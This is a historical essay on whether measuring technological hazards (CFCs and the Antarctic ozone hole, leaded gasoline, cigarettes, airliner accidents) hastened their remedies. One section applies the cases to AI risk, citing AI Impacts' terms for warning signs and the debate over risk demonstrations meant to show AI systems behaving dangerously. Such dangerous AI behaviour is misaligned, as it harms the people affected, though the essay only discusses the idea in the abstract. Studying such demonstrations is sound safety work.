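# Historical cases where measuring a technological hazard preceded its remedy

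## The question and the four hazards

A technological hazard is a property of a technology that can cause harm, whether or not it has done so yet. Four well-documented examples are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), leaded gasoline, cigarettes and airliner accidents. In each case people measured the hazard, or part of it, before they had dealt with most of it, and the wait for a remedy ran from a few months to most of a century. A remedy here means a change that removes or reduces the hazard, such as a ban, redesign, new procedure or substitute, but not a promise to act or a further study.

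Measuring a hazard did not always speed up its remedy. In 1925 a committee of scientists working for the US Public Health Service spent seven months examining 252 garage attendants, chauffeurs and factory workers, and found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline. The committee warned that longer exposure might still cause illness and asked that the research continue. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that the Public Health Service never continued it, and that the lead and car companies paid for all the studies over the next 40 years. Needleman was a party to the later scientific dispute over lead, so the chapter's judgements of motive call for more caution than its dates. When does measuring a hazard lead to its remedy, and when does it delay action or falsely reassure people?

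### What the four hazards are

CFCs are synthetic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. They are stable enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and the freed chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Thinner ozone leads to more skin cancer and cataracts, including among people who never used products containing CFCs. *Facts and figures on ozone protection*, from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), cites a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimate that controls on ozone-destroying chemicals will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

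From the 1920s, refiners added the compound tetraethyl lead to gasoline to stop engine knock, the premature ignition of fuel. Car exhaust spread the lead through air, dust and soil. Lead damages the developing brain, so children suffer most, often with no obvious symptoms. In adults, it contributes to heart disease and stroke. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that ending the use of leaded gasoline prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

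Cigarette smoke contains nicotine, which is addictive, and chemicals that cause cancer. It causes lung cancer, heart disease and chronic lung disease, mostly in smokers but also in people who breathe their smoke. These diseases usually appear decades after a person starts smoking.

Airliner accidents kill passengers, crew and sometimes people on the ground. The hazard is a changing set of faults in aircraft, procedures, training and communication, so no single ban or substitute could remove it.

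The four hazards differ in how easy the harm is to see. An airliner crash is obvious, and the difficulty is finding out why it happened. A doctor can see that a patient has lung cancer, but cannot tell from that one patient whether smoking caused it. Nobody can see the loss of a few IQ points in a single child, and detecting ozone loss takes a spectrometer.

### Detection, attribution and verification

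A measurement can do three jobs, and the history of leaded gasoline has an example of each.

Detection means showing that something harmful or abnormal is happening. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that modern people carried hundreds of times more lead in their bodies than their pre-industrial ancestors. The industry-funded toxicologist Robert Kehoe, then the leading authority on lead, had found it in everyone he tested, including farmers in a remote Mexican village, and concluded that such levels were natural and harmless. Patterson's comparison showed that the levels Kehoe found were common but not natural. It did not show how much harm they did, or how much of a given child's lead came from gasoline.

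Attribution means showing what causes the problem. Between 1975 and 1984, lead use in American gasoline fell by 73 percent and the average concentration of lead in the air fell by 71 percent. The industry had denied that the relationship was causal, but the EPA concluded in 1986 that it was. So close a match over nine years was unlikely to be a coincidence, and it suggested that other sources contributed little of the lead in the air.

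Verification means measuring after a remedy to see whether people carried it out and whether it worked. From 1976 to 1980 the lead used in gasoline fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent. The drop in blood lead was better evidence of success than a record of refinery output would have been, because blood lead is much closer to the harm.

A single year's measurement is weak evidence of whether a remedy is working. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole, the severe thinning that forms each southern spring, as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. A year later the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026). Someone who saw only one of these rankings might conclude that the ozone layer had nearly healed, or that the controls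 on CFCs had failed. The NOAA and NASA scientists attributed the size of the 2026 hole to weather, chiefly unusually strong winds circling Antarctica. They still count the controls as a success, partly because the hole would have been over a million square miles larger if the atmosphere had held as much ozone-destroying chemical as it did in 2000.

### When a measurement counts as a cause

That last comparison is between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and judging the measurements requires the same kind of comparison. A measurement drove a remedy only if the remedy would probably have come later, or been weaker, without it. Showing that someone measured a hazard before anyone fixed it is not enough, for several reasons.

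The remedy may have been under way before the measurement. Governments had been negotiating the first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention, since 1981 and adopted it in March 1985, according to the *Press Backgrounder* (2014) on the ozone treaties. The paper that announced the ozone hole came out that May. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that raised alarm about various technologies, nevertheless gives the convention as a result of the hole's discovery. The paper may well have influenced the stronger treaty that followed in 1987.

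Something other than measurement may have forced the change. Lead ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean car exhaust, and General Motors announced in 1970 that it would fit them to new cars to meet the Clean Air Act. EPA's *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives for Highway Use* (1996) describes two sets of agency rules from the early 1970s. One made unleaded gasoline available in order to protect the converters, and the other cut the lead in leaded gasoline in order to protect health, especially children's. If nobody had ever measured lead in air or blood, unleaded gasoline would probably still have reached the pumps at about the same time, and leaded gasoline would have dwindled as old cars were scrapped. The health rule is much harder to imagine without the health evidence. That rule also mattered because EPA medical officers feared that lead would return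 if engineers found a substitute for the platinum in the converters. By this test, measurement seems to have driven only part of the American remedy.

A measurement and a remedy can also share a cause. In 1970 Congress passed the Clean Air Act, and around the same time federal agencies put significant money into research on lead and health for the first time since 1925. Rising public concern about pollution could account for both.

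Historians write more often about hazards that somebody eventually acted on than about hazards that people measured and then left alone, so these four cases cannot show how often measurement leads to a remedy. They can show how it did so, or failed to, when there are records of what officials knew and what reasons they gave. Even then, the answer is a judgement of probability, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the 1970s without the blood tests.

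### Dates and lags

The European Environment Agency asked experts on a range of hazards to date the early warnings and trace how people used or ignored them for its report *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The table below makes a similar comparison on a small scale. In the table, a "binding" remedy is a legal requirement that covered a whole country and lasted.

| Hazard | First serious warning | Strongest early measurement | First binding remedy | Near-complete remedy | Lag in years |
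|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974: hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone | 1985: report of the Antarctic ozone hole | 1978: US ban on most aerosol uses | 2010: phase-out date for developing countries | From 1974: 4 to first remedy, 36 to near-complete |
| Leaded gasoline | 1922: a chemist's letter; 1924: refinery deaths | 1965: Patterson's paper | 1973: US limits on lead in all gasoline | 2021: last country stops selling it for cars | From 1924: 49 and 97. From 1965: 8 and 56 |
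| Cigarettes | 1939: German study of lung cancer patients | 1950: British and American patient studies | 1965: British ban on television advertising; US law on warning labels | None | From 1939: 26 to first remedy. From 1950: 15 |
| Airliner accidents (one fault: descending too early towards high ground) | 1974: a near miss outside Washington | 1975: official investigation of a crash at the same place | 1974: US rule requiring ground-proximity alarms | None for accidents as a whole | From the near miss: under 1 |

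In the lead row, the length of the delay depends heavily on the starting point. In the autumn of 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five at one plant died within days. EPA (1973) announced limits on lead in all grades of US gasoline that November, 49 years after the deaths and eight years after Patterson's paper. The ban on leaded fuel for American road vehicles came in January 1996, 72 years after the deaths and 31 after the paper.

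Both counts are correct, but they measure different delays. The deaths proved that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill the people who made it, but not that exhaust fumes would harm people in the street, although several medical experts said in 1925 that they suspected this. The country took 49 years to act on that grave suspicion, and eight years to act on evidence that the whole population carried abnormal amounts of lead. The shorter figure leaves out the four decades in which hardly anyone independent of the industry was taking measurements, which was a large part of the longer delay.

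The date of the remedy also depends on what counts as one. New York State banned sales of leaded gasoline soon after the deaths, and in 1925 the manufacturer suspended sales while the government's committee investigated. If either counted as the remedy, the lag would be about a year or less. The table counts neither, because the ban was local, the suspension was voluntary, and most American cars went on to use leaded gasoline. A court set aside even the 1973 limits, and they survived only because the EPA won on appeal in 1976.

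In the CFC row, the first binding remedy came seven years before the strongest early measurement. EPA (1993) describes the aerosol ban of March 1978 as a response to the initial research, which was theory and laboratory chemistry, done before anyone had observed an ozone hole. The market had started to change before the ban. CFC emissions from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978), so a table of laws dates the start of the change too late.

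Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries were to phase out CFCs by the end of 1995 and developing countries by 2010 (SARDC, *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures*). UNEP counts 99 percent of ozone-depleting substances as phased out. But the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, and Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that continuing industrial emissions are delaying the ozone layer's recovery (*Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*). UNEP expects Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level only around 2066, more than half a century after the 2010 deadline.

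The remaining rows are rougher. It is debatable whether a warning label reduces the hazard of smoking at all, so counting it as a remedy is generous. The aviation row covers only one fault because accidents as a whole have no first warning. Its very short lag makes regulators look faster than they were, because airliners had been flying into hillsides for decades before 1974.

### Why people who study AI risk turn to these cases

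AI Impacts, which studies how artificial intelligence is likely to develop, compiled its list of warning signs because such events can shape policy towards an industry for decades. It distinguishes terms that people often use interchangeably. A *warning sign* is any event that increases concern about a particular kind of existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. A *fire alarm* is an event that makes it common knowledge that the time to act has come and that acting is socially acceptable. A *warning shot*, in the definition AI Impacts quotes, is a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. This definition already includes the reduction in risk, which is the point in dispute, so an event that alarmed everyone and changed nothing would not qualify.

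The dispute matters in practice because some AI researchers spend their time on risk demonstrations, which are tests built to show that an AI system can or does behave dangerously under stated conditions. Some people hold that demonstrating a danger is itself progress towards safety, because nobody fixes a problem they do not believe in and a concrete result is more persuasive than an argument. Others hold that a demonstration counts as progress only if a fix follows. The list also includes support for this second view. Its entry on the hypothesis that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory records some efforts to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but no significant change of policy. The entry also cites a 2022 post in which the AI researcher Nate Soares predicts that warning shots will probably not change the picture much.

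Each side can also find support in the history of lead. Patterson's measurements helped end the belief that the lead in everyone's body was natural, and the federal health limits followed within a decade. The deaths of 1924 demonstrated the hazard vividly, and newspapers printed pictures of workers in straitjackets, but leaded gasoline had official approval within two years.

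## A predicted harm before it was observed

The American aerosol ban of 1978 rested on a prediction of ozone loss that Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, had published in *Nature* in June 1974. They based it on laboratory chemistry, production figures, a few measurements of CFCs in the air and a simple model of how gases mix upwards, and had not observed any ozone loss.

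### How CFCs destroy ozone

Molina and Rowland began by asking where CFCs go after people release them. Other researchers had found the two most common ones, CFC-11 and CFC-12, throughout the lower atmosphere in amounts roughly equal to all that industry had ever made, so nothing seemed to be removing them. CFCs hardly dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out. They do not react with hydroxyl, which breaks down many other pollutants, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere does not split them.

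CFCs stay in the air long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland calculated that they would last between 40 and 150 years in the atmosphere. Above about 20 kilometers, short-wavelength ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom off the molecule. Oxygen and ozone block this light from reaching lower altitudes.

Two scientists at the University of Michigan, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, had already worked out in 1973 that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone in a chain reaction. Scientists saw little reason to worry, because they thought there was very little free chlorine at that height, according to Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. CFCs turned out to be a large source of it. The chain has two reactions:

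Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first, a chlorine atom (Cl) takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), which leaves chlorine monoxide (ClO) and ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second, the chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom (O), which ultraviolet light produces by splitting oxygen or ozone. The two oxygen atoms pair up and the chlorine comes loose. Adding the reactions together, the chlorine and the chlorine monoxide cancel out:

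O₃ + O → 2 O₂

The ozone has become ordinary oxygen, and the chlorine atom can react with another ozone molecule. Chlorine is a catalyst, meaning it speeds up the reaction without being used up.

The cycle stops when a chlorine atom reacts with something else, usually methane, and forms hydrogen chloride. But chlorine reacts with methane about a thousand times more slowly than with ozone, and the greater amount of ozone at some heights makes the difference up to ten times larger. Hydroxyl can also free the chlorine from hydrogen chloride. Rowland's *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (2006) explains that such a chain can remove many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends. *Aerosol Sprays*, an article from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, gives a figure of about 10,000.

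In their 1974 paper, Molina and Rowland judged the scale of the threat to ozone by comparing CFCs with nitric oxide, a naturally occurring gas that removes ozone through a similar cycle and helps set its normal level. They found that production at the 1972 rate would eventually release chlorine about as fast as natural sources supplied nitric oxide, but they gave no percentage for the ozone that would be lost. They also calculated that if production held steady, CFCs would build up to between 10 and 30 times their existing concentration. Any damage would keep growing for some time after emissions fell, because CFCs already in the lower atmosphere would still be rising into the stratosphere.

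Their calculations covered only reactions between gases. They noted that scientists knew essentially nothing about how chlorine might react on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere.

### The aerosol bans

The first official American response reversed the usual burden of proof, so that continued uncertainty would lead to a ban. In 1975 the federal task force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (IMOS) called CFC releases a legitimate cause for concern. It suggested stopping every use that released CFC-11 or CFC-12 unless concrete proof against a major part of the theory emerged within two and a half years, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*. The task force deferred the decision to start until the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed the science.

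The Academy's September 1976 report supported the theory but advised the government to wait no more than two years for better data before regulating. Its committee had calculated that halving world emissions in 1979 instead of 1977 would change the ozone loss at any later date by no more than a sixth of 1 percent, and that the delay might cause fewer than five deaths a year after more than a century.

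The American and British governments responded differently to the Academy report's uncertain forecast. Within days, the IMOS group unanimously recommended that American regulators start drafting rules, according to Physics Today's *Academy delays decision on fluorocarbon regulation* (1976). The Food and Drug Administration soon proposed a ban on CFCs in hair sprays and deodorants, the EPA announced a phase-out, and the federal ban followed in March 1978. In Britain, the environment minister Denis Howell cited the same report that November as support for doing more research before deciding, according to Hansard (1976), the record of Parliament.

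Aerosols were also the easiest use to give up. Personal sprays such as deodorants accounted for over half of worldwide CFC releases, while home refrigerators, which mattered far more to health, accounted for less than 1 percent. Manufacturers could switch to hydrocarbon propellants, which were cheaper but flammable, or to pumps, which sprayed less finely. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American maker of aerosols, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. Without cheap substitutes and worried customers, a ban based on the theory would probably have been harder to achieve so quickly.

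Canada, Sweden and Norway also banned most CFC aerosols. The European Community did less, adopting a partial ban on aerosols and a freeze on production capacity (Rabin, 1981, *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons*). Together these steps helped limit production. DuPont, the largest producer, acknowledged in a 1986 position statement that world production had stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983.

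But the bans left CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents, and these uses were growing. Production in the United States was on course to rise by about 7 percent a year. The country accounted for about a third of world emissions, and the EPA calculated that an immediate American cut of 70 percent would reduce the eventual ozone loss only from 32 to 26 percent if other countries did nothing. In October 1980 the agency proposed to freeze American production and to make deeper cuts once other producing countries did the same.

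### The changing forecasts

In its main forecast, the Academy estimated how much ozone the world would lose, if emissions stayed constant, before ozone levels stabilized. Its estimate was about 7 percent in 1976, 16.5 percent in 1979, between 5 and 9 percent in 1982, and between 2 and 4 percent in 1984.

The changes came mostly from new laboratory results. Shortly before the 1976 report, Rowland, Molina and a colleague found that ultraviolet light breaks down chlorine nitrate more slowly than expected. This compound forms when chlorine monoxide combines with nitrogen dioxide, temporarily removing both. Including it cut the predicted loss by a factor of about 1.85, although nobody had yet shown that the compound existed in the atmosphere. Uncertainties in seven reaction rates could together change the models' results fivefold. By January 1981, new measurements of such rates had lowered the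 1979 forecast to about 10 percent.

The forecasts of ozone loss were less contradictory than they look, because every later estimate fell within the range of 2 to 20 percent that the Academy gave in 1976 around its estimate of 7 percent. The National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982), the Academy's third assessment of CFCs, describes itself as an account of current knowledge in rapidly developing fields. WMO's 1985 assessment still called it "perhaps surprising" that predictions had varied so widely when the outline of the chemistry was so simple.

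To anyone following only the headline number, though, the danger seemed to have shrunk by more than three-quarters between 1979 and 1984. The EPA had proposed its freeze when the forecast was highest but did not turn the proposal into a rule, and the United States adopted no major new CFC controls before 1985. The lower forecasts weakened the case for acting, but it is hard to say by how much. A new administration that disliked regulation took office in January 1981, and the aerosol ban had already dealt with the use most people knew about.

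The lower predictions were falsely reassuring. The Academy's 1976 panel had warned that its range did not account for important reactions that scientists had not yet recognized, and the later models still lacked the reactions on particles that help to cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, notes that the models failed to predict either the hole or the extent of the loss elsewhere. According to the European Commission (1980), British government scientists disputed the use of a single global figure because any loss would vary with latitude and season. The discovery of the ozone hole later strengthened their objection.

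### Industry's case for waiting

CFC producers argued that governments should not regulate until someone had measured a significant loss of ozone. In June 1975 DuPont promised in a *New York Times* advertisement that if reputable evidence showed a health hazard from ozone depletion, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds." *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper, quotes the advertisement and treats the pledge as part of a strategy of denial. It also quotes the company's chairman calling the ozone depletion theory "a science fiction tale" a few weeks later.

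The pledge did not specify what evidence would count or who would judge it. In 1979 DuPont could still say, accurately, that nobody had detected any depletion. It did not announce that it would phase out CFCs until March 1988, as INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) records.

The producers began jointly funding research in 1972, before there was any evidence of harm, and expanded the program after the 1974 paper, according to the CMA Fluorocarbon Program Panel's *Effect of CFCs on the Atmosphere* (1985). Tobacco companies also called for more research, so the call alone does not show whether a company wants an answer. The CFC producers had some reasonable arguments for waiting. The theory was new, the forecasts kept changing, and CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable, unlike some of the substitutes. If ozone declined only gradually, there would be time to act after the first signs of loss.

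Rowland replied that the companies were also relying on a hypothesis, that releasing CFCs was safe, and had no data to support it. Rabin, a law professor who had worked at the EPA, answered that by the time anyone could measure ozone loss, emissions might already have passed the level of tolerable risk. Whether he was right depended on how soon a loss would show up and how quickly it would stop.

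### Could anyone have measured the loss in time?

The Academy's 1976 forecast implied that ozone would at first decline by about 0.1 percent a year. Past emissions should already have removed about 0.5 percent. But natural fluctuations could raise or lower global ozone by 5 percent, ten times as much. According to the European Commission (1977), the amount over a single place in the middle latitudes could vary by 25 percent from day to day. Even after 50 years, the forecast loss of 3.5 percent would have been smaller than the natural fluctuations.

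Scientists can detect a trend smaller than the fluctuations around it by averaging many readings, because random ups and downs partly cancel. Slow natural cycles are harder to remove, since over a decade or so they can look like a trend. Averaging does not correct for drift in an instrument's calibration. A drift of 0.1 percent a year would produce a false decline as large as the predicted real one, or hide the real one completely.

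In 1977 Congress ordered NOAA to monitor the stratosphere for early signs of change. Benedick recalls that when negotiations on the Montreal Protocol began in late 1986, 30 years of measurements had still not shown a statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. The lack of a measured loss was only weak evidence that CFCs were safe, because the models predicted no global loss from existing emissions for at least another 20 years. Both sides would therefore have predicted a flat record.

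A rough calculation from the 1976 forecast shows how waiting for a detectable ozone loss could have prolonged the harm. If the loss was 0.5 percent in 1976 and covered half the remaining distance to 7 percent every 50 years, it would have reached 2 percent, assumed here to be the smallest loss that monitoring could reliably detect, in the mid-1990s. Even if every country had stopped releasing CFCs then, a loss of about 1 percent would have remained in the 2040s, because the gases would leave the atmosphere as slowly as they had built up. In practice, governments would also have needed years to agree on a ban, and factories years to replace CFCs.

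Waiting to act until ozone loss had been measured was not a workable rule for CFCs. That rule can work when damage appears early and stops soon after its cause does, but CFC damage did neither. The rule also depends on damage growing smoothly. Over Antarctica, according to Benedick, chlorine more than tripled from its natural level with no visible effect on ozone before ozone collapsed.

The wait that the Academy had recommended was more defensible because it had a deadline and was meant to improve the measurements behind the forecast, such as reaction rates, which scientists could obtain in a laboratory within a few years. The Academy's panel expected two years of vigorous work to narrow the uncertainty from a tenfold range to a fourfold or fivefold one. By 1979 the range was 5 to 28 percent, a little under sixfold, which was much of the narrowing the panel had expected. But the best estimate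 had more than doubled, and even the bottom of the new range was above the "few percent" at which the Academy had advised regulating. For aerosols, waiting would have led to the same decision a little later. Waiting would have been dangerous if the two years had been renewed every time the forecast changed.

Internationally, governments settled for more measurement. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to cooperate on research, monitoring and the exchange of information, but set no limits on CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted other countries to restrict aerosols, while the European Community had wanted a cap on production capacity. Each side proposed roughly what it had already done at home, and they could not agree on either proposal. The convention did allow members to add binding protocols later.

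## Field measurement of the Antarctic ozone hole

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985 without any limits on CFCs. In May, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over the survey's Halley station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) reports that scientists had expected a global loss of only about 1 percent a decade. The Halley measurements were not designed to test that forecast, and nobody was looking for a trend in spring.

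### The record at Halley

Staff at Halley, on the Atlantic side of Antarctica, began measuring ozone in 1957, during a worldwide research program called the International Geophysical Year. They wanted to improve weather forecasts and check theories of how the atmosphere circulates. Molina and Rowland's paper on CFCs was published 17 years after the measurements began.

The observers used a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares the strength of sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs one of them much more strongly than the other, so the more ozone there is overhead, the weaker that wavelength becomes relative to the other. Leaving aside a correction for light scattered by the air, the amount of ozone X is:

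X = (R₀ − R) / (μ × Δα)

Here R is the logarithm of the ratio between the two intensities at the ground, and R₀ is the same quantity above the atmosphere. Δα is the difference in how strongly ozone absorbs the two wavelengths, and μ is the length of the sunlight's path through the ozone layer relative to a vertical path. Because the method uses a ratio, haze that dims both wavelengths equally has little effect on the result.

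Scientists report ozone measurements in Dobson units (DU). At ground-level pressure, 100 DU of ozone would form a layer 1 millimeter thick. A normal reading is around 300 DU, and scientists now count any area below 220 DU as part of the ozone hole, as Kovac (2026) notes in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*.

Halley's position helped. It is far enough north for observers to start work earlier in the spring than at the South Pole and catch the lowest values. The hole is also often off-center towards the Atlantic, which brings it over Halley.

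For years, staff converted each reading into an ozone amount with slide rules or logarithm tables, and a backlog built up. Shanklin, a physics graduate who joined the survey in 1977 with no background in meteorology, supervised the entry of the handwritten sheets into a computer and wrote programs to process them. By chance, the backlog covered the decade in which ozone began to fall.

In 1983 the survey planned an open day. Newspapers were reporting that spray cans and exhaust from the supersonic airliner Concorde might destroy the ozone layer. Shanklin wanted to reassure visitors by showing that the latest ozone readings were no different from those of 20 years earlier. The readings were similar overall, but the springtime values seemed to be getting lower.

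Scientists had not been looking for ozone loss in the Antarctic spring. Chemists expected CFCs to do most of their damage high in the stratosphere, at around 40 kilometers, and especially in the tropics. Farman and a colleague had also found that Antarctic ozone varied least from year to year around the end of January, which made that a sensible time to look for a slow drift. But this drew attention away from spring, when a very large change was happening.

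A graph of the lowest 11-day average in each spring convinced the team of the loss. The open-day graphs had not, because spring ozone was expected to vary widely with the weather. Averaging over 11 days smooths out most of the daily swings, but a much longer average would have hidden the loss. A 40 percent drop lasting one month lowers a 12-month average by only about 3 percent, close to the small loss the models had led people to expect.

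The record nearly ended in the early 1980s, when the survey was looking for savings and considered cutting ozone monitoring at Halley because nothing seemed to be changing. If the monitoring had stopped in 1981, the survey would have missed ozone at Halley first falling below 200 DU in October 1983. Benedick writes that in 1985 the British government, which opposed strict controls on CFCs, stopped funding the Antarctic mission that had found the hole, and that American chemical companies replaced the money. He calls the government's motive obviously political, but he was negotiating against the British at the time.

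### Why NASA did not report it first

A NASA satellite, Nimbus-7, had been mapping ozone since 1978, so it seems odd that news of the hole came from one hand-operated instrument. Benedick gave the popular explanation to the US Senate in 2005, saying that satellite computers missed the collapse because programmers had set them to reject any reading far below what the models predicted. He also wrongly described the Halley data as balloon measurements, so his testimony is less reliable on the instruments than on the diplomacy.

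Bhartia and McPeters, of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, give a different account. The software calculated ozone amounts using 21 standard profiles, or typical patterns of ozone at different heights, with total ozone ranging from 200 to 650 DU. It could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them. Processing was about nine months behind, and the team did not reach the October 1983 data until June 1984. The software then flagged a large share of the readings over Antarctica, and the team noticed within hours.

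The team first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was well past its one-year design life, but soon ruled this out. They then looked for ground measurements to compare and found South Pole readings in the published international data. These showed about 300 DU, a normal value and about twice what the satellite had recorded.

The South Pole readings were wrong. According to Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), somebody had read the wrong channels on the instrument, and the station's scientists withdrew the data in 1986. Halley's readings could have shown whether the satellite was right, but the British survey had not sent them to the international archive. NASA had to wait for the South Pole's readings from the following spring, which agreed with the satellite. In December 1984 the team submitted a summary to a conference, where it presented the first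 map of the hole in August 1985, three months after the *Nature* paper.

Other chances to connect the two records had already been missed. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA balloon group to ask whether satellites confirmed values of around 200 DU. The group did not handle satellite data, and nobody at NASA had yet processed that month's readings. Shanklin also wrote to the center that coordinated ground checks for the satellites, and got no reply. At a conference in 1984, the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi reported unusually low ozone over Syowa station, but his report attracted little notice.

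Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, so their account deserves some caution. Farman was less kind in an oral-history interview, saying that the software had flagged about 70 percent of the October data and that nobody was looking at it. The conference summary is good evidence that NASA scientists had recognized the low values before the British paper came out, but weaker evidence of how quickly they did so. Schmidt also dates the start of processing to August 1984 rather than June.

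In the summer of 1984, the team had a strange satellite result, a trusted ground station that contradicted it, and no second reliable ground record. Bhartia and McPeters accordingly call for more high-quality measurements from the ground and from balloons, while Schmidt puts more blame on poor communication between research groups. The popular story is untrue, but its lesson, that software should not discard a result because theory makes it look impossible, is sound. It has some bearing on what happened, because the standard profiles covered only the range that scientists were used to, but following it would not have resolved the contradiction between the satellite and the ground station.

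About 22 months passed between the low ozone readings of October 1983 and the Prague conference where NASA showed its map of the ozone hole. The processing backlog took up roughly eight of those months, the conflict with the South Pole data about six, and the wait for the conference another eight. Better ground data would have removed only the roughly six months caused by the conflict.

NASA also lacked a long enough record. Satellites had measured values of around 200 DU over Antarctica as early as 1970, so the surprise was the steady decline rather than any single low reading, and the decline was clear in Halley's 27 years of data. Schmidt thinks that NASA, the Japanese or the South Pole group would soon have reported the hole if Farman's team had not. If so, the Halley paper sped up the discovery by months rather than years, though without Halley's record scientists might have argued for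 longer about whether the low values were new.

### Did the ozone hole produce the Montreal Protocol?

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialized countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It also covered halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

The timing suggests the hole influenced the negotiations. In March 1985 the same governments had failed to agree on any limit. The *Nature* paper followed in May, and the *New York Times* printed a NASA image of the hole that November. Formal talks on the protocol opened in December 1986 and took nine months. Forecasts of ozone loss had been shrinking until 1984, so they do not easily explain why governments became more willing to agree. The hole was also easy to picture, and people already associated ozone loss with skin cancer.

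The diplomacy had started before the hole's discovery, and the Vienna Convention already allowed for binding protocols. Benedick told the Senate that most scientists at the time of the talks saw the hole as an anomaly that did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. The arguments for controls rested on predictions of gradual global ozone loss, as they had in the 1970s. Bhartia and McPeters also think that the hole arguably did not directly influence the signing of the Montreal Protocol, although they have no doubt that it helped persuade the public and policymakers to accept the phase-out.

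The terms of the treaty support this view. Molina and Rowland had calculated that even half the 1972 rate of production would eventually raise CFCs to between 5 and 15 times their 1974 concentration. Negotiators who believed that CFCs had already destroyed 40 percent of the spring ozone over Antarctica would hardly have accepted a cut that let the gases keep accumulating.

However, Benedick's testimony does not show what worried ministers, legislators and voters at home. He insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the science, so he had good reason to keep an unexplained phenomenon out of the formal argument.

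By 1987 governments also had a shared account of the science. In 1984 NASA and NOAA had begun an assessment with WMO, UNEP, the European Commission and other bodies. About 150 scientists from various countries worked on it for more than a year and produced three volumes. Earlier, governments could cite different national reports or, as the American and British governments did in 1976, draw opposite conclusions from the same report. Benedick considers an agreed body of data a prerequisite for the Montreal Protocol.

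American industry had also changed its position. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs, accepted international controls. DuPont endorsed a worldwide limit at about the same time. Benedick credits the growing scientific consensus, but commercial motives probably helped. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act had allowed the EPA to regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer. American companies therefore risked rules at home that their European competitors would escape, whereas a treaty would bind both.

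Substitutes made the treaty easier to agree on, although many did not exist yet. According to Benedick, the best available technology could not at first meet the treaty's targets. By guaranteeing that the market for CFCs would shrink, the treaty made it worthwhile to look for alternatives. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. AT&T, working with a small Florida company, soon announced that a solvent made from citrus fruit could replace one of the CFCs used to clean circuit boards.

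The agreement still nearly failed. Late in the talks, Reagan administration officials who opposed controls tried to reverse the American position, and some suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The ridicule that followed helped persuade President Reagan to personally decide in favor of strong controls. Public alarm about the hole may have mattered most at moments like this, when a government had to decide whether to hold its position.

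The hole probably made the treaty come sooner or go further, but countries would probably still have agreed to some limits on CFCs without it. The evidence for the hole's influence is much stronger for the years after 1987, once scientists had worked out what caused it.

### What caused the hole

Farman's team had blamed CFCs. They plotted spring ozone on the same graph as CFC concentrations, with the CFC scale upside down so that the two sets of points fell together. The match was striking, but matching trends are weak evidence of cause, because many other things changed over the same years.

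Scientists were considering two other explanations. One was that the winds had changed, so that air containing little ozone was rising from the lower atmosphere. The other was the solar cycle, the rise and fall in the sun's activity over about 11 years. Halley's record was already evidence against both. It covered more than one solar cycle, and Farman pointed out that temperatures and winds over the station had not shifted while ozone fell.

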